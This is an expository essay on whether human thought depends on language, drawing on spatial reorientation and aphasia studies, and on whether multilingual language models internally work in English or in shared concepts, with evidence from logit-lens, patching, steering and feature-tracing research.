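Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the full effect of shadowing. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had told their students only that something would happen and to try to notice it. Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, gave 19 students the same vague instructions. They told another 19 that they would have to find a hidden object, and gave them a practice trial. In a second experiment, 16 students with the vague instructions pictured a block letter and said "yes" or "no" for each point on its outline, depending, for example, on whether it lay at the top or bottom.

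The table shows the average number of correct choices in four trials with the blue wall. Someone who relied only on the room's shape would average about two.

| Instructions and second task | Without the second task | With the second task |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instructions, shadowing speech | 3.32 | 2.68 |
| Clear instructions and practice, shadowing speech | 3.74 | 3.48 |
| Vague instructions, picturing letters | 3.56 | 2.06 |

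With vague instructions, shadowing worsened students' performance, but they still used the wall colour more than chance would predict. With clear instructions, shadowing made no significant difference. Picturing letters reduced students' performance to the level they reached in an all-white room. This was a larger drop than shadowing caused, but the difference was only marginally significant. Ratliff and Newcombe suggest that shadowing may interfere with a non-linguistic spatial system.

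The second group had practice as well as clearer instructions, and not all of them did the shadowing trials first, so the design leaves some doubt about what helped them. A supporter of Carruthers could also say that the practice trial let students settle on a phrase such as "left of the blue one" in advance. But other studies also suggest that his view is wrong. In *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (2008), Ratliff and Newcombe found that people relied more on landmarks in larger rooms. In *Spatial reorientation*, Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues found that a spatial task also caused interference. *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation* reports that shadowing disrupted performance only when the instructions were unclear and there was distracting visual information, and that shadowing nonsense syllables had much the same effect as shadowing meaningful prose. If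 shadowing stopped people from forming the sentence they needed, clearer instructions should not have made so much difference.

All these experiments assume that people can't use language for two tasks at once. If shadowing leaves part of the language faculty free, then succeeding at a task while shadowing doesn't refute Carruthers, and failing at it is weaker evidence for his view.

Another problem is that chicks, pigeons, monkeys and fish, which have no language, have all used a landmark together with the shape of an enclosure to find the right place. Carruthers replies that they may use the cues one after the other. A monkey could turn towards the coloured wall and then pick the end with the right shape, without ever having a thought that contains both cues. This is possible, but if a monkey can solve the task without a combined thought, an adult's success doesn't show that the adult had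 one. A 2002 commentary on Carruthers, *The spatial reorientation data do not support the thesis …*, denies that these studies give any reason to accept his view.

Results from toddlers are also a problem for this view. When Learmonth, Newcombe and Huttenlocher (2001) made the room four times as large, children of 17 to 24 months did use the landmark. Carruthers suggests that the longer walk to the corner gives children time to put together a sentence they can only just manage. This might explain why four-year-olds improve in larger rooms, but it is hard to believe of children under two, who are years away from using phrases such as "left of the blue wall". Carruthers would have to say that they, too, use the cues one after the other.

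Together, the studies make it likely that language sometimes helps adults keep track of a combination of cues, but they do not show that adults need language to do so.

### Thinking after the loss of language

Brain damage can take language away from adults who have already acquired a full stock of concepts. Rosemary Varley studied a man with severe aphasia who could neither produce nor understand sentences and had kept few words other than nouns. He still drove and managed his family's finances. He also passed tests of causal reasoning and of false belief, in which he had to work out what someone with a mistaken belief would do. Varley explained the false-belief tests to him with nouns and mime.

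In 2024, the cognitive scientists Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson used evidence of this kind, along with brain imaging, to argue that language serves communication rather than thought. Imaging shows a network of brain areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds strongly when people read or listen to sentences. It responds much less, if at all, when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or work out what other people believe. If people did these kinds of thinking by forming sentences, the network should be active during them.

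Carruthers can accept most of this, since he claims only that thoughts which combine subjects need language. He cites Varley's patient as evidence that much adult thinking survives without language. The more specific test he proposes is whether people with severe aphasia fail at tasks that combine the outputs of several modules but pass equally demanding tasks within one. Managing a family's money probably draws on several kinds of knowledge, but someone might use them one at a time. It is also hard to tell whether a patient has lost grammar or only the ability to take in and produce sentences. In the second case, LF could be intact.

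That last reply leaves little to distinguish LF from Mentalese, since LF would survive in someone who cannot use sentences and would operate outside the brain areas that process them.

Language could still help people think without being the medium of thought. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner cites evidence that people with aphasia can think in abstract categories, but more slowly and less accurately. He also describes Nedergaard and Lupyan's (2024) finding that people who report little or no inner speech did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not noticeably worse at switching between tasks or learning abstract visual categories. Carruthers's 2002 account can accommodate such people because it allows thoughts in LF without any imagined sound.

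### Carruthers's later view

Carruthers later came to think that the shared medium is a sensory workspace, which makes information available to many of the mind's systems at once. It contains sights, sounds and imagined versions of them, together with the concepts attached to them. Judgements and decisions influence what enters the workspace but do not enter it themselves. Inner speech enters it because it is imagined sound. The person mentally rehearses speaking, then hears and interprets the imagined words.

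This fits the evidence from aphasia better, since someone who can no longer use sentences could still combine information in visual images. But it makes natural language only one of several ways to combine information, and gives less reason to expect the integrating level to be entirely sentence-like.

One difficulty for this account is fragmentary inner speech, which is hard to explain as rehearsed action, according to *‘What the…!’ The role of inner speech in conscious thought*. Another is that, to pass information between modules, inner speech would need to be both imagined sound and a representation that carries its own interpretation. Peter Langland-Hassan has argued that it can't be both. Others reply that inner speech can have the right kind of content if attention and other control systems regulate it.

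### Linguistic without being English

If Carruthers was right in 2002 that LF joins separate kinds of thought, then English speakers think in sentences, but little in those sentences may be specific to English. The French sentence *Chaque étudiant a lu un livre* has the same two readings as "Every student read a book", and the same two structures account for them. Many generative linguists believe that languages differ mainly in how they order and pronounce their words, and much less in LF. English speakers ask "What did Mary read?", while Mandarin speakers ask the equivalent of "Mary read what?". On an influential analysis, "what" is at the front of the LF in both languages. The LF that joins kinds of thought could therefore have phrases and scope, as sentences do, and still be largely the same for speakers of different languages.

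LF as Carruthers describes it would contain *étudiant* for a French speaker and "student" for an English speaker. This puts LF in the language-bound column of the table of four cases, but only because of its words. Its structure could be language-neutral.

Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) taught Russian–English bilinguals new arithmetic and new facts in each language and then tested them in both. The students retrieved exact numbers better in the language in which they had learned them. The language made no difference for approximate numbers, or for facts from history and geography that did not involve numbers. So thoughts about exact numbers seem to be tied to the words of one language, but many other thoughts do not. The result for history and geography is a slight problem for Carruthers's view, because such facts often combine several subjects. He suggests that people may form them as LF sentences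 and then store them in some other format.

*Inner speech and the meeting of the minds* (2002) suggests that differences between speakers could instead lie in how LF and the sound of sentences support working memory. Two people with much the same LFs could then find different thoughts easy to keep in mind.

States that a language model shares between French and English prompts are therefore not evidence against a linguistic integrating level. A more informative test would put "Every student read a book" in contexts that favour one reading or the other. If the model's states differed between the two readings, and differed in the same way for the French sentence, that would suggest a level with the structure of language but no strong tie to English.

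### A language model as inner speech

Carruthers's view also suggests a way to build AI systems. Buckner argues that a language model on its own lacks much of what a thinker needs, such as stable goals and memories that last across conversations. He proposes using it as the inner speech of a larger system, in which other components handle perception, memory and action.

One of his examples is Inner Monologue (2022), a system from Google's robotics researchers. One component describes the scene in English, another reports whether an action succeeded, and a language model uses these reports to write the next step. All of them add to the same text. When a person asked the system to move blocks into bowls of a different colour, the language model listed which block should go where, and the system then made and checked the moves one at a time. When a block was too heavy to lift and the text included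 a hint about this, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

Words can also help a single model work through a problem. Tree of Thoughts (2023) has a language model write out several possible next steps, rate them and continue from the best. In a game where players make 24 from four numbers, GPT-4 succeeded 7.3 per cent of the time unaided and 74 per cent with this method.

Such gains don't always depend on what the words mean. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained models to produce rows of dots before answering. With the dots, the models reached 94 to 100 per cent accuracy on two artificial tasks they couldn't otherwise solve, apparently because the extra positions let them do more computation. Inner speech might help people partly for a similar reason, and Buckner wonders whether "um" and other pauses also help in this way.

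Inner Monologue joins the outputs of its components with English text because its designers chose to. The vectors inside the language model that reads and writes this text could still be language-neutral.

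## The case that language models work in English

A model that learns mostly from English text could learn a fact, such as that people give flowers as gifts, separately in each language, or it could learn the fact once in English and learn to translate. Learning to translate needs much less text in the other languages, and Llama-2 had little of it, since English made up 89.7 per cent of its training data and Chinese 0.13 per cent. Wendler and colleagues cite studies in which models did better on non-English questions after first translating them into English. They set out to test whether Llama-2 does something similar without being told to.

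### From a French word to a Chinese one

The experiments used three tasks, each with one obvious next word. In the translation task, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. In the repetition task, the prompt gives several Chinese words, each written twice, then a new word for the model to repeat. The cloze task is a fill-in-the-blank sentence like the one about flowers.

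Wendler and colleagues focused on Chinese because many Chinese words are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. This let them use the logit lens to read the probabilities of 花 and *flower* directly at every layer. For German, French and Russian, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the right word and left out words that start like their English translations.

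In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's late, and rose steeply in the last five layers. All three sizes of Llama-2 showed this pattern, as did Mistral-7B, a model from another developer.

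The repetition task is the most surprising case, since copying a word doesn't require knowing what it means. In German, French and Russian, the English translation still became likely before the word itself. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model must understand the prompt to see that it calls for copying. But in Chinese, the word to be copied became likely at the same time as its English translation or earlier. They suspect that tokenization explains this, because all of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13 per cent of the Russian ones. Estonian fits this explanation poorly, because it also overtook English in the middle layers when Llama-2 copied Estonian words, though almost none of them had their own token.

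### Three phases

A lens that prints *flower* ranks words against one another, but it doesn't show how much of the state concerns the next word at all. To measure that, Wendler and colleagues compared the directions of the states in the largest Llama-2 model with the rows of W_U. Their measure, token energy, amounts to:

token energy of h = typical cosine between h and a token's row ÷ typical cosine between two tokens' rows

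Here "typical" means the root mean square. A state with an energy of 1 would be as close to the vocabulary as an average token. A state with an energy of 0.2 points mostly in directions that barely affect the word scores.

They also measured the entropy of the lens's predictions. An entropy of 14 bits is as uncertain as a choice among about 16,000 equally likely tokens, and 1 bit is as uncertain as a coin toss. When the model translated into Chinese, the measurements fell into three phases:

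| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 0.2 | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 0.2 | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to about 0.3 | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues suggest that in the first phase, the model assembles tokens into words and larger units of meaning. In the second, it works with concepts, whose vectors lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much English. In the third, it turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards information it no longer needs, which raises the token energy. They call English a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense" because, on this account, Llama-2 doesn't translate *fleur* into English and then start again from the English word.

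The low token energy supports part of this, since it shows that the middle states contain much more than an English word, but it doesn't show that the rest is neutral between languages. Information about English grammar, for instance, might also lie in directions that have little effect on the word scores. Another of their analyses points towards a broader role for English. In a map of the states and tokens, with distances based on the lens's probabilities, the paths from German to Chinese passed through a cluster of English words. The middle states seemed close to English words in general, as well as to the one correct English word.

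### Nouns and verbs in English

Tasks with a single correct word can't show what happens when a model writes whole sentences, so Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the logit lens to open-ended text in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They gave Llama-3.1-70B the start of a French sentence about a boat, and it wrote about the calm water of a lake and then the sun. Before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun". It showed no English equivalents for *du* and *le*. In a Dutch example, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the verb *kweken* ("grow"), which might mean that the model plans some words in advance in English.

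To find out how common this is, they had each of four models write 720 sentences. For every word, GPT-4o looked through the English words that the lens had produced and rated the closest match from 1 to 5. A close synonym or an exact translation counted as passing through English. These are the results for Mandarin:

| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words that passed through English |
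|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Words passed through English less often in models trained on more languages. But Aya is also the only one of the four with Mandarin among its main training languages, so its low figure might reflect its training in Mandarin more than the number of languages it was trained on. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely more on English because they have less room for separate representations. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Aya has half as many parameters as Llama but a lower figure.

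Nouns and verbs passed through English most often. In Aya and Llama, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, since no single English word could match French *du* ("of the") well. But Dutch *en* has a one-word match, "and", and it still didn't pass through English in their example.

French grammar is another reason to expect the difference. If Llama is about to mention the sun, it must choose between *le* and *la* before it writes *soleil*. English "the sun" doesn't determine the choice, so the model needs some information about the French noun at that point, even if the lens still shows an English noun.

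### Steering with English vectors

Schut and colleagues also tested whether English vectors can steer text in other languages. They built a data set of 72 words, with ten example sentences and ten open-ended prompts for each word in each language. "She took a", for instance, could continue with "bus" but also with "walk". For each topic, they computed a steering vector as a difference between states:

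v_love = h(sentences about love) − h(sentences about hate)

They computed this vector separately for each language, using the sentences in that language. A second vector, such as the difference between Dutch and English states, pushed the output towards the desired language. They counted a trial as a success if the model used the target word without lapsing into repetition or nonsense.

Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and output were in another language. For example, English examples usually steered a Dutch sentence towards animals more effectively than Dutch ones. English vectors also worked across a wider range of layers. Schut and colleagues argue that if models used a universal concept space, vectors from all languages should work about equally well.

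That doesn't quite follow, because some vectors may be better measurements of the same thing. Suppose the vector from language L is v_L = c + e_L, where c is a concept common to all languages and e_L is error from the particular sentences used. If the error is larger for Dutch than for English, the English vector will steer better even in Dutch, whether or not c belongs to any language. Larger errors for Dutch would not be surprising, since the models are best at English and Llama-3.1 splits the test words into an average of 2.09 tokens in Dutch and 1.39 in English.

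The vectors for the same topic in different languages also had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, whereas two random directions in a space of this size would have a cosine near 0. So most of what steers the model towards a topic is shared between the languages, although each vector also has a part that the others don't share.

Other steering results are mixed. According to Schut and colleagues, *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* found that English vectors did about as well as vectors from the target language, or slightly better. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares single-language vectors with vectors that combine several languages. Combining languages helped Gemma-3 in languages with little training data, such as Hausa and Sundanese, and did little harm in others. It lowered Qwen-3's success rate by more than 5 per cent. It helped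 Llama-3.2 in Icelandic and Estonian, for which the English vector was a poor fit. The best source of a steering vector therefore depends on the model and is not always English.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether facts have a separate language component. They took a model's states for "the capital of Canada is" in English and in Dutch and mixed them in varying proportions:

α · h(Dutch prompt) + (1 − α) · h(English prompt)

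If each state is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for its language, every mixture should still yield Ottawa, and only the language of the answer should change. Accuracy stayed roughly between the levels for the two languages. The models tended to answer in English, and the paper presents this as further evidence of an English-centred space. The result is at least as good evidence that the languages share a representation of the fact itself.

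### A weak and a strong claim

"The model thinks in English" can mean two quite different things:

- The weak version is that the middle states lie closer to English words than to words of the input or output language.
- The strong version is that English vocabulary and grammar do the work. The model expresses the content in English words, arranges them as English does, computes with the result and translates it at the end.

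Wendler and colleagues assert the weak version for Llama-2 and reject the strong one. Schut and colleagues go further, claiming that models "make key decisions in a representation space closest to English". They mean that a model picks its nouns and verbs in or near English and then translates them. If so, English vocabulary helps determine what the model says. But they don't claim that English grammar does, and their results for conjunctions and determiners are hard to reconcile with a model that composes whole English sentences.

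The two groups therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Schut and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference may arise because a model encodes a concept in several ways but uses only some of them when it writes, or because a task with one correct word calls for different processing from writing open-ended text.

The strong version makes predictions that the weak one doesn't. English uses "bat" for both the animal and the stick used to hit a baseball, while French has *chauve-souris* and *batte*. If a model passes only through the English word, it should sometimes confuse the two when translating from French into Chinese. If its states merely lie near "bat" and also encode which meaning is intended, it should not have this problem. Wendler and colleagues propose studying such words, but their experiments don't include this test.

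### Newer models

The weak version has held up in some later models, though to varying degrees. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) found that English dominated the lens's output for Llama-3.1-8B until the last layers. For Aya-23-8B, several languages appeared in the later layers, with English still the strongest. Their main example is a translation from English to Chinese, where some English is expected anyway. On the same task, the lens's output for a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese was mostly Chinese.

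*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) avoided this problem by using translation between languages other than English. English words still competed strongly in Llama-2-7B, less so in Aya-23-8B and least in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. Instruction training made little difference, even though its data is often less multilingual. The same internal states also looked more or less English depending on the method, which complicates any comparison between models.

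Most of this evidence comes from readouts, but Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to find when a state begins to determine the language and content of the output. They paired a translation that a model does badly, such as Kashmiri to Chinese, with a translation of the same sentence that it does well, such as Hindi to English. They then copied the state at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied a state from a good run on a different sentence.

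In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patches before layer 15 did almost nothing. Around layer 16, when the good run was a translation into English, most outputs switched to English, whether or not the copied state came from the same sentence. From layer 17, states from the matching sentence began to do better than the control. In a four-choice reading test, copying from a language in which the model had answered correctly gave 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. States from other questions never did much better than chance. When the good run was in another language, the output mostly switched only at layers 22 to 24, and far less often. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B went through the same stages in the same order, although the first two stages were less distinct in Llama.

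Qian and Scherrer conclude that models start from an English default, add content and settle on the final language late, an order that resembles the one in Llama-2. But the patches that produced English came from prompts that asked for English. The results therefore show that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for Swedish, which fits an English default, but not that a translation from Kashmiri to Chinese normally goes through English.

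The result is mixed evidence for the strong version. A single direction can switch the output to English whatever the sentence is about, so this part of the state works more like a language setting than an English sentence. But the content appears a layer later and could still take an English form. The patches also changed only the last position in the prompt, so this method may miss information at other positions.

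If a model relied on English internally, its performance should also drop when its internal language varies. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested this on translation and on questions about geography and culture. Keeping to one internal language was not always necessary for the best performance, apparently because the last layers adapt to the target language anyway. This result is a correlation across prompts, so it is only modest evidence against the strong version of the claim.

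The strong version fits best where models write out their reasoning. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) that translate a request into English and plan in English before they answer. The English sentences are part of the process here, and researchers can remove them. When the experimenters took away the translation tool and compared runs of similar length, the agents behaved less consistently across languages, and the effect was larger for models that had translated more. When told to reason in the language of the task, two of the models did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

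## The case that language models work in concepts shared across languages

When the logit lens shows *flower* halfway through a translation from French into Chinese, either of two mechanisms could be responsible. The model might store the French and Chinese concepts in different forms and convert between them. Or, as Wendler and colleagues suggest, it might have a single concept of a flower that it uses for every language and that happens to lie near the English word. The two mechanisms should lead to different results when researchers move part of the model's state from one prompt into another.

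### Moving the language and moving the concept

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested these predictions on pairs of translation prompts. In one pair, the first prompt requires Llama-2-7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian (*libro*), and the second requires it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese (柠檬). Each prompt begins with five worked examples that indicate which languages to use.

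The researchers copied the state at the end of the book prompt and pasted it over the state at the end of the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. They repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts. The model's answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer | What the copied state changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Nothing |
| 12–16 | *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) | The language |
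| 17–31 | *libro* ("book" in Italian) | The language and the concept |

At layers 12 to 16, the copied state specified Italian as the output language but did not yet contain the concept of a book, so the model translated "lemon" into Italian and produced *limone*, which is not the correct answer to either prompt. Before layer 12, the state at the end of the prompt seems to contain almost nothing about the task. Copying in states from prompts that listed random words in random languages did not disrupt the translation at those early layers either.

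To move the concept without the language, the researchers had to replace the state at a different position. They copied the state at the last token of the German word *Buch* ("book") over the state at the last token of the French word *citron* ("lemon"), at a chosen layer and all later ones. The end of the lemon prompt still contained the request for Chinese, but the concept now came from a position that held "book". When the replacement started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered 书, Chinese for "book". When it started later, "lemon" had already reached the end of the prompt.

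These two experiments show that the output language and the concept take effect separately, but not that the concept is language-neutral. The model could identify Chinese as the output language, retrieve a specifically German representation of "book" and convert it to Chinese.

### Averaging a concept over several languages

To convert between any two of ten languages, a model with language-bound concepts needs 90 conversions, whereas a model with shared concepts needs only ten ways of putting a concept into words, one for each language. Dumas and colleagues chose averaging as a test because the two accounts imply different results for it.

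Suppose concepts are shared. Then the state at the word for "book" in language i is roughly

h_i = c + l_i

where c is the concept and l_i is information about the language. The average over k languages is

mean = c + (l_1 + … + l_k) / k

If languages share a vector for the concept "book", averaging over several languages preserves the concept in full and blurs the language-specific parts together. If each language instead has its own, unrelated vector for "book", an average over five languages would contain only a fifth of each vector. When converting German to Chinese, the model would receive the German signal mixed with four others, so it should translate worse.

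The researchers averaged the states for "book" from five prompts, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and a different output language for each. They pasted the average into the prompt that translates "lemon" from French into Chinese. The probability of 书 rose above its level with the single German source. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different worked examples brought no such gain, so the improvement came from the variety of languages. Dumas and colleagues compare it to a majority vote, since the word in any one language may match the concept imperfectly and averaging cancels some of the errors. Averaging over languages also helped in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B.

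This is strong evidence against a separate code for each language. A state could still contain a lot of information about its own language, as long as later layers can extract c.

The design's one weakness is that Chinese was both the output language and one of the five source languages, so the average included a state from the Chinese word for "book". Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *When Meanings Meet*, a study of EuroLLM-1.7B, which was trained mainly on European languages. They left English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average, which in one case still left 42 language pairs. They also used a wider range of nouns (398) and checked the whole answer instead of its first token, because words such as "organ" and "organizer" can start with the same token. For most language pairs, the model produced the transplanted concept at least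 as accurately as it translated the same word normally.

However, their manual check suggests that a higher score doesn't always mean averaging has produced a cleaner concept. The French word *coin* means "corner", but EuroLLM copies it as "coin" when translating into English. States averaged over other languages made the model more likely to translate such words, perhaps because there was no longer a French spelling to copy. Other gains came from the model picking the expected sense of an ambiguous word.

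The averaged states also work outside translation. Dumas and colleagues inserted them into prompts that ask for a dictionary definition, and Llama-2 defined the concept about as well as when it was asked about the word directly. They scored the definitions automatically by similarity to real ones, so the scores may miss subtle errors. But a state that can support a whole definition must contain more than a cue for the next word.

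Nearly all of this evidence concerns common nouns with an obvious translation. Dumas and colleagues did not test words that have no single-word equivalent in many languages, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. Such concepts might be much more closely tied to their language.

### Language and content at different layers

Qian and Scherrer's patches revealed an early switch to English, then the content and then the final language. They also tested what triggers the early switch. In one control, they pasted in the average state from all the good translations. In another, they added the average difference between good and bad runs to the original state. In Gemma-3-4B, both interventions switched the output to English about as effectively as a state from the matching sentence.

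The depth of the three steps varied between models. The table gives it as a percentage of the way through the layers:

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 47% | 50% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 59% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 44% | 75% |

The output language was hard to change, especially between closely related languages. In Gemma, at most 12 per cent of outputs switched from Norwegian to Swedish and 8 per cent from Ukrainian to Russian, compared with 44 per cent from Khmer to Chinese. The information that separates Norwegian from Swedish may lie at positions that the patches didn't change, such as those in the worked examples.

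The results for Llama-2 differ slightly, with a request for Italian taking effect before the concept did. It isn't clear whether the difference comes from the models, the languages or the use of single words instead of sentences. Dumas and colleagues also cite a study by Fierro and colleagues that used factual questions and found the opposite order to theirs. The evidence that language and content are separable is therefore better than the evidence for any particular order.

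### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Patching moves whole states, so it doesn't show which computations use the concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace those computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to a recognisable concept. The researchers then traced which active features contributed to the answer, and checked the result by changing those features in Claude itself.

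They gave Claude a sentence asking for the opposite of "small", in English, French and Chinese. In each language, the main steps were the same:

1. At the word "small", *petit* or 小, features that represent small size become active.
2. At the end of the prompt, features for antonyms become active in the middle layers.
3. Together, these lead to features that promote words for "large".
4. Meanwhile, other features register the language, partly from the opening quotation mark, and help select "large", *grand* or 大.

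Twenty of the 27 features in the shared parts of this account were active for all three prompts. But only ten had enough influence to appear in all three simplified diagrams, so the computations were similar but not identical.

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced one part of the computation at a time:

| Part replaced | Where | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation: antonym → synonym | End of the prompt, middle layers | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
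| Operand: small → hot | The word "small", early layers | An opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language | End of the prompt, first few layers | An opposite of "small", in the new language |

The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is hard to explain if the model has a separate French procedure for finding antonyms. However, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength, which is far outside the model's usual range. The effect appeared at about four times normal strength in all three languages, which at least suggests that the features fit each language equally well.

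The experiment doesn't test whether the model combines the operation and the operand in a sentence-like structure, such as OPPOSITE(SMALL). An unordered collection of the two concepts would be enough to find the answer, because "opposite" can only be the operation here and "small" can only be the operand.

In Claude, replacing a group of identifiable features changed the output language. When Qian and Scherrer tried something similar in Gemma, using features they had checked by hand, the output stayed in its original language. Copying whole states at the same point, however, put 76 to 97 per cent of outputs into English. A model's language setting may be spread over many features, or the available features may not capture it.

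To find out whether sharing extends beyond simple prompts, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its French and Chinese translations. They measured the overlap as

overlap = features active in both ÷ features active in either

If an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 60 features and share 40, they activate 80 different features between them, so the overlap is 40 ÷ 80, or 50 per cent. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, where translations shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. According to Anthropic, the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in the larger model. This fits Schut and colleagues' suggestion that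 smaller models have less room for representations that don't depend on English, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

English still had a special position in Claude. The features that promote words for "large" had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones, which depended more on extra features for producing a word in a particular language. The English quotation mark also worked differently, mostly by suppressing features that would otherwise have promoted words in other languages and held back the English word. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output, so English matters most when the model turns the concept into a word.

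The method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose to present successful cases. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given. The most important step, from "small" to "large", seems to depend on how the antonym features change those patterns, so the method misses part of it.

### Grammar

The antonym experiment concerns word meanings, but models also have to handle grammar, where languages differ more. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) looks for shared representations of number, gender, tense and similar properties across 23 languages. It studies Llama-3-8B, which was trained mainly on English, and the more multilingual Aya-23-8B.

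They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to approximate each state as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

h ≈ b + f_1·v_1 + f_2·v_2 + …

Here b is a constant vector, v_1, v_2 and so on are the features, and f_1, f_2 and so on are their strengths, most of which are zero. The researchers also trained a probe to detect each grammatical property in each language, and found the 32 features with the most influence on each probe. For the same property, these sets overlapped by up to 50 per cent between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

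In Llama-3, removing every feature that at least two languages shared reduced the probes' accuracy to 61 per cent on average, not far above chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64 per cent, so this quarter accounted for most of the drop.

Some of these features also affected what the model wrote. While Llama-3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish, Brinkmann and colleagues set a single feature to an unusually high or low value. This often changed the intended property, such as from present to past tense, and rarely changed the others. For some properties, one feature wasn't enough, and the researchers had to adjust the strength of the change for each language and property. Some features that strongly affected a probe also had little effect on the output, so some of what the languages share may play no part in the model's writing.

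The measured overlap may be somewhat too high because the autoencoder learned its features mostly from English text. It may have had little opportunity to learn a feature for something English lacks, such as a Finnish case ending. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoder also reconstructed states from other languages well, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues studied circuits, which are groups of connected components that carry out a task. In a case study of English and Chinese, they found evidence that models use the same circuit when both languages require the same grammatical process. This suggests that models can share procedures across languages, as well as the features those procedures use.

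### Sums, code and pictures

If the middle layers represent meaning rather than the words of a language, they might also represent the meaning of inputs that aren't sentences. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* tests this with arithmetic, computer code, images and sounds.

In Llama models, the states for "5+3" and "five plus three" were similar, as one might expect since their symbols have similar meanings. But the state for "5+3" was also closer to the state for "two plus six" than to those for sums with a different value, so the states reflected the result as well as the symbols.

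The researchers then intervened on equations such as "4=1+3". At the plus sign, they added a vector computed from sums written out in English words and meant to reduce the next number by one. At the best settings, the model wrote "4=1+2+1" in over 90 per cent of cases. If the vector had affected only the choice of digit, the model would have written the false equation "4=1+2". The rest of the calculation adjusted to the changed number, which is much better evidence of a shared representation than similarity between states.

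An experiment with Chameleon, a model that processes both images and text, used pictures containing two colours. The researchers replaced the model's internal states for one colour with a vector for the English name of a third, then asked the model which colours the picture contained. At the best layers, it named both the new colour and the untouched one in more than 80 per cent of cases. The untouched colour served as a check, because if the inserted word had simply biased the model towards saying that word, the answer for the other half of the picture should have changed too. However, the experiment covered only 48 cases and four simple colours.

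Llama-2 often completes a Python instruction as `range(end)`, which counts up from zero. Adding the difference between the vectors for the English words "start" and "end" made it write out the starting point, as in `range(0, end)`, in up to 67 per cent of cases.

These results suggest that models have something like an integrating level, where a word and a patch of colour can affect the same later computations. But the vectors used in the arithmetic, code and image experiments all came from English. The experiments show that English can influence how a model processes a picture, but they don't show that a vector from a picture could influence English text in the same way. Developers also commonly build models that handle images on top of an existing language model, so images may have to fit into a space that text has already shaped.

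### Shared concepts and English

Averaging a concept over several languages would also work if a model first converted every word into English. The states for *Buch* and *libro* would then both contain "book", and their average would too. The patching experiments are therefore much stronger evidence against separate codes for each language than against a single code based on English. The same is true of the antonym features in Claude, which could in principle be English features that French and Chinese prompts also activate.

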